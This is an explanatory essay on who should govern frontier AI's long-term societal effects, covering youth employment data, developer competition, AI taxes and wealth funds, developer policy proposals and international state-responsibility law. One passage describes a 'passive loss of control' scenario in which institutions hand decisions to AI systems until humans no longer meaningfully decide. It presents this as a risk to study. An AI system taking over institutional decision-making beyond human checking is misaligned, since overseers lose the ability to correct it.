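# Should States Govern the Long-Term Societal Effects of Frontier AI?

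## What is to be governed, and who could govern it

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text and computer code, answering scientific questions, or operating a computer for a user. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

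Such models may change societies over decades, apart from any accidents they cause or prevent. People disagree about whether national governments, the companies that train the models (the "developers"), or international bodies should govern that change. The choice depends a good deal on what one takes "governing" to include.

### Why so few companies build frontier AI

In the first stage of training, a frontier model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This stage takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. Developers then refine the model's behaviour, which takes less computation but a great deal of human labour. A leading system now costs hundreds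 of millions of US dollars to develop from scratch, and few organisations have the money, chips and specialists to do it.

Universities used to do much of this work. In an essay for Just Security, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman writes that academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014. By 2022, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones. In 2021, the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

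Older abilities spread quickly, though. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computation for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that sum, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3. A government that wants to influence the newest models therefore has only a few companies to deal with, but to influence what slightly older models do to its economy, it has to deal with everyone who uses them.

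Writers define "frontier" differently. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word for models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety through misuse or accident. Bengio and colleagues use it for particularly capable general-purpose AI. The broader definition suits a discussion of slow effects, because a model can reshape a profession without threatening public safety.

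### Sudden harms and slow changes

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to shut down a power grid or engineer a pathogen. The harm has a date and a culprit, and a safeguard could usually have stopped it at some point. For example, the model might have refused the request, or the grid's operator might have noticed the intrusion.

Long-term societal effects are changes that build up over years across a whole society: in work, in the distribution of wealth, in political power, and in how far people control their own institutions. Nobody has to intend them. Bengio and colleagues place effects on jobs and on human autonomy under "systemic risks", by which they mean risks that result from widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. (The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase differently, for the large-scale harm that a general-purpose model might do.)

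There is already some evidence of AI's effects on work. Studies reviewed by Bengio and colleagues found that after the release of ChatGPT, employment of younger workers fell in US jobs with high exposure to AI, while employment of older workers in those jobs held steady or rose. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment. A graduate who could not find a first job as a writer in 2025 may have been affected by a change that did not yet appear in the national figures.

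Wealth could also shift through ordinary business decisions. When a firm replaces part of its payroll with an AI subscription, money that used to go to employees goes to the shareholders of the firm and of the AI developer. If enough firms do this, income shifts from workers to owners of capital. AI may also widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that its effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

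One example concerning political power is the public dispute in early 2026 between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked that the model not make lethal decisions or be used for mass domestic surveillance. Even if one sympathises with the request, it meant that a private company was negotiating with a government over how that government may use force and watch its citizens. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) mentions the dispute and argues more generally that private firms now make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI: what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it.

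Bernardi and colleagues describe how human control of institutions could erode without anyone planning it. A company board, a ministry or a military command finds that an AI system makes some class of decisions more efficiently than its staff do, and hands those decisions over. Others do the same for the same reason. Eventually the systems produce more work, and more records of that work, than people can check, so the institutions rely on AI auditors as well. People still hold the offices but no longer decide much. Bengio and colleagues call this "passive loss of control". It is a scenario unsupported by data such as employment statistics, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about how likely it is.

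The line between sudden and slow harms is somewhat blurred. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" path to catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. On this path, governance would have failed years before the sudden collapse.

The important difference for governance is that slow harms often come from the uses people want. A developer can train a model to refuse help with a pathogen, though this hinders some students and scientists with honest reasons to ask. But it cannot sensibly train a model to refuse to displace workers, because the same act may both displace a worker and raise productivity. Bengio and colleagues make this point about labour markets. They also note that layers of safeguards mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do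 less about systemic risks.

### Four tasks of governing

Governing frontier AI involves at least four tasks: deciding what is acceptable, finding out what is happening, compelling compliance, and helping society adapt or compensating those who lose. Anderljung and colleagues address the first three by calling for safety standards, ways to give regulators a view into development, and enforcement. Bernardi and colleagues address adaptation, which they define as any measure that takes the spread of AI as given and reduces the damage. Their examples range from human review of high-stakes decisions to payments for people who lose their jobs, which could in principle exceed the lost wages.

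The case of the graduate without a first job illustrates this division. Deciding what is acceptable means deciding how much entry-level work a society will give up for cheaper services. Finding out what is happening requires linking records of AI use to employment records, and Bengio and colleagues report that such data are scarce, particularly outside the United States. Compulsion might mean a limit on automating certain roles, and adaptation might mean income support or retraining, although studies of retraining show mixed results.

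Decisions about what is acceptable often take the form of a threshold, and three kinds are common. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm that someone will accept. For example, a regulator might say that no model may have more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of contributing to a thousand deaths (the numbers are invented).

A capability threshold is a specified level of ability at which a model requires predetermined safeguards. For instance, a developer might promise to restrict access to any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Such promises are typical of frontier safety policies, the rules on testing and safeguards that 12 companies published or updated in 2025.

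A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The computation is measured in FLOPs (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), added up over the whole of training.

Capability and compute thresholds trigger duties for individual models. They do not measure how many employers use a model in place of junior staff, so they can give at most an early warning of slow effects. A risk threshold could in principle cover such effects, but someone would have to estimate the probability and size of, say, the weakening of a parliament. Bengio and colleagues note that setting thresholds is especially hard for risks with wide societal impacts.

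### Three candidates

In this discussion, "state" means a national government, including its legislature, courts and agencies. The term covers the EU where it acts as a state, but not US states such as California and New York. States can fine, license and forbid, and they can tax one group to support another, so they are the obvious choice where governance requires compulsion or compensation. They are less able to get the information they need, because developers hold much of it and outsiders know particularly little about models that companies use internally. A state can order disclosure, but it then needs staff who understand what they receive. Its reach is also limited, since a company may look for a more permissive jurisdiction.

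Developers are the first to see what a model does, because they test it before anyone else can use it. They also hold the records of its use, and they can alter or withhold it without waiting for a legislative vote. In practice, they decide which risks are acceptable, even if they have no formal right to. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. But a developer cannot bind its competitors, and it does not see a country's employment records. No developer has taken on the task of compensating people across a whole society, either. Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact, and OpenAI committed $50 million to AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

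International bodies can gather evidence across borders and propose common standards. A new UN scientific panel on AI, for example, met for the first time in July 2026. But these bodies have little power to compel, because nearly all global norms on AI are non-binding. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries were party to all seven of the most important international initiatives, while about a hundred were party to none. In that year's Global Digital Compact, UN members committed to aligning their digital laws with human rights law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. The UN also collects no taxes that could fund support for displaced workers. States would therefore have to do most of the enforcing and paying.

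None of the three could do everything alone. The dispute is over who holds final responsibility when several share the work. Motives complicate this dispute. In his Just Security essay, Chesterman observes that the actors with the most leverage over AI are the least interested in regulating it, and that those most interested have the least leverage.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a difficulty that every candidate to govern AI faces. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but do not know enough about its social harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the passage and complain that many who cite it engage little with the rest of his argument.

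Action on frontier AI can come too late. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall them. Social changes can also be hard to reverse. A profession that hires no juniors for ten years cannot make up the missing experience in the eleventh. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes a 2002 passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general point that even a long decline may depend on choices made near its beginning.

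Acting early also carries risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that moves too soon may entrench ineffective or harmful measures. This differs from what *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) and other works call the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. A parliament that could pass a statute overnight would avoid the pacing problem but would still lack the evidence to know what the statute should contain.

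*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out: keep regulation flexible enough to change as knowledge grows, or try to predict early which futures a technology might bring. Collingridge trusted flexibility more. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and prefer decisions they could correct. He also warned against relying on a few very large units with specialised and expensive infrastructure, and companies now build frontier AI much like this. The weakness of flexibility is that regulators who wait for evidence may act only after the damage is done.

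Anyone who wants states to govern the long-term societal effects of frontier AI has to explain how a legislature could act on effects it cannot yet measure, or how it could reverse them later. Those who trust developers have to explain why a company that notices the early signs would act on them when its rivals do not. Supporters of international bodies have to explain how many governments could agree before the changes become hard to reverse.

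### Two meanings of "state responsibility"

The phrase "state responsibility" can mean two things. In political argument, it is the claim that states ought to govern something, here the long-term effects of frontier AI. In international law, it is a doctrine about when a state must answer for harm, which can include failing to take reasonable measures against harm by private parties under its jurisdiction. A state can have one kind of responsibility without the other. It might have to answer to its neighbours for the conduct of a developer that it is badly equipped to supervise. It might also be the right body to protect its workers from a slow loss of income, even if no international court would hold it liable for failing to do so.

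## The case for states

People who want states to govern the long-term societal effects of frontier AI rely mainly on three independent arguments. The first is that competing developers do not bear all the harm their haste causes. The second is that only states have some of the necessary powers, such as taxation. The third is that people whose lives a technology changes should be able to choose and remove the people who make decisions about it.

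### The cost of haste

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who have no part in deciding on it. Factory smoke is the usual example. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues applied this idea to AI developers, which gave the case for regulating frontier AI much of its present form. They wanted guardrails to stop the pursuit of innovation from imposing "excessive negative externalities on society". They welcomed self-regulation as a first step but doubted it would protect the public well enough. The options they considered included an authority that could penalise breaches of safety standards, and licences for deploying, and perhaps developing, frontier models. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though they did not write on their employers' behalf. Their subject was public safety, so whether the argument also covers jobs or political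 power is a separate question.

An example with invented numbers shows how competition can lead developers to rush. Two developers are each about to release a model. Each can be careful, testing for longer and releasing later, or be fast, testing less and releasing sooner. If both are careful, each earns 3. If only one is fast, it takes most of the market and earns 4, while the careful one earns 1. If both are fast, they share the market again but with worse products, and each earns 2. Outsiders suffer harm if either developer is fast.

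| A's choice | B's choice | Profits of A and B, no fine | Profits of A and B, fine of 1.5 for being fast | Are outsiders harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | No |
| Fast | Careful | 4 and 1 | 2.5 and 1 | Yes |
| Careful | Fast | 1 and 4 | 1 and 2.5 | Yes |
| Fast | Fast | 2 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

Without a fine, A earns 1 more by being fast whatever B does: 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if B is fast. In game theory terms, "fast" dominates "careful". B is in the same position, so both are fast and earn 2, although both would have earned 3 by being careful. With a fine of 1.5 for being fast, "careful" dominates: A earns 3 instead of 2.5 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0.5 if B is fast. The same is true for B, so both are careful and neither pays the fine.

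Developers might still restrain each other without a state, because their haste hurts them too. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and each values next year's profit at a fraction *d* of this year's. If both always take care, each earns profits worth 3/(1 − *d*). A developer that stops taking care earns 4 once and then, because its rival retaliates, 2 a year from then on, for a total worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Taking care is more profitable whenever *d* is above one half, and most companies value next year's profit more than that. Mutual restraint is likely to fail, however, if a developer believes that the next model will permanently decide who wins the market, or if it cannot see how thoroughly its rival tests.

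A private agreement helps outsiders even less when haste suits both developers. If each developer in the example instead earned 3.5 when both are fast, A and B would have no reason to restrain each other, and the outsiders, who would still suffer, would have no say. This is the case where the externality argument for a state really applies. The fine would also have to be larger, at more than 2.5, to make care the better choice whatever the rival does.

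A fine deters haste only if the regulator can detect it. In the original example, a developer gains 1 by being fast, so a fine of 1.5 works only if the chance of paying it is above two in three. If the chance is one in four, the fine has to exceed 4. That is the most a developer can earn in the example, and a company cannot pay more than it has. The regulator also cannot fine a rival abroad, which would still gain by being fast.

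The regulator also has to define haste in advance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has met this problem several times in its own voluntary rules. He writes that with a rigid list of requirements, those that matter little may well take 95% of the compliance effort, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its list much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

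For effects on work, the externality argument is weaker than it appears. Suppose an agency switches to an AI model. Its translators lose their income, but its customers get cheaper translations. Economists do not normally treat the translators' loss as a reason to fine the cheaper supplier, just as they see no reason to fine a baker who wins customers from another baker. If the gains exceed the losses, they usually advise letting the change happen and compensating the losers.

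That advice assumes that somebody will in fact compensate them. Drawing on theoretical work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Anthropic (2026) argues in its Economic Policy Framework that governments should steer the technology's rollout or spread it out if the tools of redistribution are imperfect and the disruption is large. At around 10% unemployment, Anthropic would support rules to manage the pace of displacement, provided they apply to all firms. It writes that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to the others.

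Training beginners is a clearer case of an externality. A law firm pays to train a junior, but a later employer may get much of the benefit. Firms therefore have some reason to train too few people even without AI. Until now, juniors have at least done routine work in return, and a model that does this work more cheaply further weakens the incentive to train them.

### What has happened to employment

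*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for the United States, using records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of workers up to June 2026. It compares occupations highly exposed to AI (roughly, those whose tasks AI can do or help with) to less exposed ones, separately for younger and older workers.

They found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since the team first described it in August 2025.

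The 19% figure compares two groups and does not mean that a fifth of the jobs disappeared. Suppose young people's employment started at 100 in both groups. If it grew to 110 in the less exposed occupations, it would have fallen to about 89 in the exposed ones. If it grew to 125 in the less exposed occupations, it would have risen slightly in the exposed ones, to about 101.

In July 2026, however, Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, saw no significant impact of AI in the United States in his synthesis of 18 months of the company's economic research. This fits poorly with Amodei's warning, in an essay the month before, that lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology". It conflicts less with the payroll study than it seems to, since that study also found no general displacement. Anthropic accepts in its framework that entry-level workers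 in the most exposed occupations have seen weaker employment growth, citing the first version of the payroll study and a paper that McCrory co-wrote.

The cause is harder to settle. Critics objected to the first version of the payroll study as soon as it appeared, Fortune (2026) reports, although the study had controlled for other economic shocks. Any rival explanation has to account for why young workers are affected and experienced ones are not, and why this pattern is stronger in exposed occupations. Technology companies that hired too many juniors during the pandemic and then stopped would produce a similar pattern, but that effect would probably fade, and the gap has kept growing. A continuing shift of junior office work to other countries would fit the timing better, and payroll records from US employers cannot easily rule it out.

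So present data support closer measurement and some attention to people looking for a first job, but they do not support a permanent income for everyone on the ground that AI has already destroyed work on a large scale. The need for measurement is an argument for states, because the best evidence so far depends on one payroll company's client records, whereas tax authorities hold earnings records for nearly everyone. Amodei concedes that governments have access to kinds of data that his company, Anthropic, lacks. Anthropic also wants governments to require AI developers, itself included, to report how customers use their models and what happens to the workforce.

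### Adaptation and the powers of states

Bernardi and colleagues offer a useful way to work out which tasks need a state. They trace a harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Interventions at the first two steps change which AI systems exist and who can get them. Adaptation covers the other three. "Avoidance" makes the harmful use harder or more costly, "defence" keeps it from succeeding, and "remedy" limits the damage afterwards.

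They apply this to fake videos and articles meant to sway an election. A law against election interference is a form of avoidance. Public awareness campaigns and tools that show where a video came from are forms of defence. Remedies include an open investigation and, in extreme cases, a second election. Some of these measures need no government, since a newspaper can check a video and a social network can verify that its users are human. But only a state can make interference a crime or order a new vote.

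Bernardi and colleagues do not think controls on developers are enough. They argue that as training gets cheaper, governments would have to supervise ever smaller organisations and perhaps, one day, individual citizens, which would be both impractical and undesirable. People adapt to some extent without being told to. For example, pedestrians became more careful as cars spread, but Bernardi and colleagues also attribute part of the fall in pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom to speed limits and road safety campaigns.

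States have a wide range of powers to influence how AI affects work. Labour law can require a firm to consult its staff before it automates their jobs. Competition law can stop a developer from buying its rivals or forcing customers to take its products as a bundle. Public education can change what people learn before they enter a shrinking profession. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, sorts the options by purpose. "Brakes" slow automation down, "steers" influence the choices of employers and workers, and "buffers" strengthen the safety net. "Shifts" change the role of paid work, for instance through a shorter working week.

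Companies can do some of this voluntarily. A firm can retrain its own staff, and a developer can give money away. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had committed $200 million, though few details were available. Spread over the US labour force, that would be a little more than a dollar per person.

### Taxes, public funds and income support

AI could reduce the tax revenue that usually funds buffers. States generally tax wages more heavily than income from capital. If AI shifts national income from workers to owners of capital, revenue may shrink relative to the economy just as more people need help.

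Take an economy with a total income of 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The state taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, so it collects 18 + 6 = 24. Now let AI raise total income to 120 while wages fall to 48. The same rates bring in 14.4 + 10.8 = 25.2. The state has slightly more money, but its share of national income has dropped from 24% to 21%. To get back to 24% without touching the tax on wages, it would have to raise the rate on capital from 15% to 20%. (The rates are invented, but Anthropic makes the same argument in its framework.)

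Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published ideas for new taxes, which they themselves would have to pay. OpenAI calls the proposals in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory". According to Fortune (2026), they include higher taxes on the largest capital gains and on corporate income, measures aimed at lasting profits from AI, and possibly taxes "related to automated labor". Anthropic lists taxes on capital gains and consumption, as well as levies on AI use, measured by revenue, computation or tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes).

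The choice of tax matters because each option has different drawbacks. A levy per token is the same whether the model writes an advertisement or helps a doctor, and it is hard to collect from a firm that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines. A levy on computation could reach that firm, but it would also give companies a reason to build their data centres in another country. A tax on revenue is easy to assess from a developer's accounts, but it misses models that the developer uses only internally. A higher tax on capital gains avoids most of these problems, but it also falls on investors who have nothing to do with AI. Anthropic admits that the broad approaches may lack precision and that those tied to displacement are harder to administer, and says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the worst scenario.

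A state could make its citizens part owners of AI instead of taxing its current owners. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, for which policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to provide the starting capital. According to passages quoted by Moneywise, the fund could invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI. It could then pass the proceeds directly to citizens, according to The Decoder's summary. If AI lowered wages and raised profits, the fund would gain value when people needed it most.

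The obstacle is how large the fund must be. A fund that pays out 4% of its value a year must hold $25,000 for every person it pays $1,000 a year. For about 340 million Americans, that is $8.5 trillion. The money has to come from taxes, shares that companies hand over, or decades of reinvested returns.

The economist Mariana Mazzucato has made a more general case for public stakes in new industries. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she argued that states create and shape markets as well as repairing their failures. She pointed to the public money behind the internet, satellite navigation and the touch screen, and thought that taxpayers who bore the early risk should share in the rewards. Her view gives the state a larger role than the externality argument does. A fine for haste affects how quickly companies build AI, but a state that invests in them or is a large customer can also influence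 what they build it for. However, a state that owns shares in AI developers profits from the haste it is supposed to restrain.

Anthropic would start with individual accounts. The US government already puts money into investment accounts for newborn children, and Anthropic wants to extend these to young adults and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, perhaps with shares in AI companies. Holders could withdraw money to retrain or move house. At 6% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,800 in ten years and $3,200 in twenty. That might pay for a course but would not replace a salary, and Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts alone cannot make up for permanent job losses in the near future.

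The rest of its framework ties government action to the unemployment rate:

| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, monthly payments to people who have used it up or cannot find a first job |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income replacement, with new taxes, a basic income or wealth funds as candidates |

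Wage insurance supports people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. For example, a worker whose pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000 might receive half the difference, $7,500 a year, for a limited time. Anthropic cites US evidence that the scheme raises employment enough to pay for itself, along with less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. The evidence on longer unemployment benefits is more favourable. During the Great Recession and the pandemic, they helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage people from looking for work.

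The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for support against the harm that the payroll study describes. It can stay near 5% while people in their early twenties fall further behind, and it excludes anyone who gives up looking for work. A graduate who has never held a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance. Anthropic's monthly payments would help such a person, but they belong to the second tier and would begin only after a recession-sized rise in unemployment. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of income. Governments could easily add employment among new entrants to that list and let it trigger support on its own.

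A government would also have to judge whether a shock is temporary. Tax credits that keep people in their jobs make sense if demand for their work will recover. If it will not, the same credits may prop up unproductive firms and, Anthropic warns, link income more closely to employment when society may need to weaken that link.

### Who should be able to decide

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how many entry-level jobs a society should give up for cheaper services. According to the legitimacy argument, the people affected by that decision should be able to choose who makes it and to remove them later. Voters in a democracy can remove a government. A developer's customers can leave and its shareholders can replace the directors, but a translator who has lost her clients to an AI model may be neither a customer nor a shareholder.

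Some developers accept much of this. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". He wants democratically accountable standards, independent verification and transparency to replace what he calls a "fragmented system of private governance".

One objection is that national elections leave out many of the people affected. A call-centre worker in Manila may lose her job to a model built in San Francisco, but she can't vote for the US Congress or OpenAI's board. State governance still offers her some protection, because her own government can tax AI services sold in the Philippines and support her income, but it gives her no say in what the developer builds. She would need an international arrangement for that, or a US government that considered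 foreigners' interests without any electoral reason to do so.

Elections also work badly when nobody can tell who caused a problem. Voters can punish a minister for a failed bridge, but they will find it harder to punish anyone when a profession stops hiring over twelve years, under three governments and through the separate decisions of a thousand firms. If officials come to rely on AI systems for their decisions, as in the scenario from Bernardi and colleagues in the previous section, replacing those officials may change little. The right to remove officials is therefore more useful when a state also publishes regular measurements of AI's societal effects and names an authority that must respond to them.

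The argument covers only states whose citizens can actually remove their rulers, and even for those states it supports a right to decide only within limits. Amodei worries that AI will become too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he wants checks on both. He cites the East India Company as a firm that took on some characteristics of a state, and he fears that governments could use automated weapons and surveillance to entrench their own power.

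State governance can be legitimate even if civil servants don't do all the work. A legislature can decide how much risk is acceptable and let private experts test the models, as long as it can dismiss the experts and change the standard. Under Amodei's proposal, the testing could fall to a government agency similar to the US Federal Aviation Administration, or to private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

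### Developers who ask for national law

Amodei argues that transparency was the right demand in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and that the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. Amodei would require a qualified third party to test models above a compute threshold for dangers in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei would also let the government block a model's release if the risk is unacceptable.

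Writing in September 2026, Lehane asks Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourns. The requirements would depend on a model's capabilities and apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier. Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports laws in the US states, and Lehane announced its backing for four more Californian bills, including some it had earlier declined to endorse. He hopes the US states will converge on a common standard that Congress can then adopt, an approach he calls "reverse federalism".

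Some people question the motives behind these requests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would revive the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. When OpenAI asked California to add to its AI safety law in August, an expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing a catastrophe may be only part of the company's intention.

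The two-developer example suggests that the motive may matter less than one would think. Each developer earns 3 when the fine applies to both and 2 when there is none, so even a purely selfish company could sincerely want the law. The same company would oppose a fine that its rivals escaped, and might well favour one that also kept new competitors out. Its support is therefore decent evidence that competition makes restraint costly, but not much evidence that the particular rules it proposes are good for everyone else.

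The two companies' requests are also narrower than the subject of long-term societal effects. Amodei would let a regulator block a model only for his four kinds of risk, partly to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The regulator could not stop a release on the grounds that it would put too many people out of work. Lehane's proposals for Congress likewise concern safety and security. On work and wealth, OpenAI has so far offered ideas for discussion, while Anthropic firmly supports some early measures but leaves the largest questions of redistribution open. Soribel Feliz, a former technology adviser in the US Senate, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI deserved credit for "putting this on paper".

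The arguments for states are strongest where a task requires someone to tax, pay benefits across a whole society, or bind every competitor at once, but they do not show that a particular state will do these things well. Unemployment insurance in the United States illustrates both points. Governments could raise the money to support millions of people who lost their jobs in the pandemic, which no developer could have done. But many US states ran the programme on outdated computer systems, and by Anthropic's account they took months to put emergency extensions into effect and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

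## Whether international law already makes states responsible

Some states may already have a legal duty to supervise AI developers. Under international law, a state can be responsible for harm that a private company causes if the company's conduct counts as the state's own, or if the state failed in its own duty to prevent the company from causing harm.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

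Lawyers call the first possibility "attribution". The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for it in the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of the text as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything.

A state is always responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as ministries, courts and armies. In a federation this includes regional governments, so California's official acts count as acts of the United States. A state is also responsible for the acts of a private body that exercises governmental powers under its law, such as a company that runs a prison. Other private conduct counts as the state's only if the state later adopts it as its own or if, under Article 8, a company acted on the state's instructions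 or "under the direction or control of" the state.

Courts interpret "control" narrowly. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) still declined in 1986 to attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because the US government had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. By that standard, a government that licenses a developer or buys its models does not control what the developer does in its own laboratory.

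A state might be responsible if its defence ministry used an AI system to attack a foreign network. The legal scholar Jaemin Lee considers it unsettled whether states are responsible for what highly autonomous systems do, but a contributor to Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the existing rules on attribution can cover such systems. Even if that is right, it does not establish state responsibility when only a company is using the system.

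### The duty to take care

In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The judges wrote that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

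In an earlier arbitration, a tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 for fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farmland across the border in Washington State. Lawyers derive the "no-harm rule" from such cases. It requires a state to take reasonable measures to prevent activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant harm to other states. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state is judged on its effort rather than the result. A government that inspects a chemical plant properly is not in breach if a hidden defect makes the plant explode. If it has no inspectors, it may be in breach even before anything goes wrong.

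The ICJ applied this duty to climate change in a July 2025 advisory opinion. It called the standard of due diligence "stringent", given how serious the threat is, and held that a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to regulate private emitters. How much a state must do depends partly on its means and on the available science. Advisory opinions are not binding, but governments and courts take them seriously.

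The judges' reasoning seems to suit frontier AI, since private companies create the risk and a few rich states have jurisdiction over them. But the judges could draw on decades of climate treaties and on scientific findings that governments had formally accepted. Comparable treaties for AI have only been proposed, and experts disagree about its most serious risks.

### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

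Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must regulate AI even without a new treaty. Their subject is human extinction, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many experts believe that AI might cause human extinction. Nobody can give a reliable probability, but it is not zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, a state that faces a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration of 1992.
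3. This is now a general principle of international law, and it applies outside environmental protection.
4. Human rights law obliges states to protect life as well as not to take it. That includes protecting it from private parties and from grave dangers that remain uncertain.
5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI before scientists agree on how dangerous it is.

Druzin and colleagues infer from cases about other dangerous activities that a state would need rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision, as well as remedies for victims. They leave the details open. They rely on human rights law partly because it has courts and committees that can hear complaints. There might be no court to hear a claim based on the precautionary principle alone.

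Their own footnotes give reasons to doubt that precaution is a general principle of law. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. In 2011 judges of the law of the sea tribunal saw "a trend" towards customary status. In 2024 the same tribunal held that states must apply a precautionary approach, but the case concerned marine pollution. The ICJ's climate opinion also treats precaution as part of due diligence, but it concerns climate change. Extending precaution to AI is a reasonable analogy that no international court has yet adopted.

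**The precautionary principle may allow states to act without obliging them to.** James Crawford, who guided the Articles on State Responsibility to completion, wrote that one can read the principle to mean that precautionary regulation "is justified". That is weaker than a duty to regulate, but still useful to states. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges let governments base health rules on a respected minority opinion among scientists. A state that blocked a dangerous model could defend itself against a trade complaint in much the same way, but on this reading a state that did nothing would not be in breach.

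The law of the sea tribunal's 2011 opinion gives Druzin and colleagues a better precedent for an obligation. The judges held that due diligence requires states to act on "plausible indications of potential risks" from seabed mining. However, that duty applied to states that had sponsored the mining companies under a treaty, and no state sponsors OpenAI in that sense. Druzin and colleagues would also make developers prove that their models are safe before release. They concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support, and the ICJ declined to read such a reversal into a river treaty in 2010.

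**Is the danger foreseeable enough?** In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about a killing that the police had failed to prevent, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of "a real and immediate risk" to the victim's life. The risk of extinction from AI would hardly meet that test. The UN Human Rights Committee sets a looser one in its General Comment 36 (2019), which requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", including those that are not imminent and may never come true.

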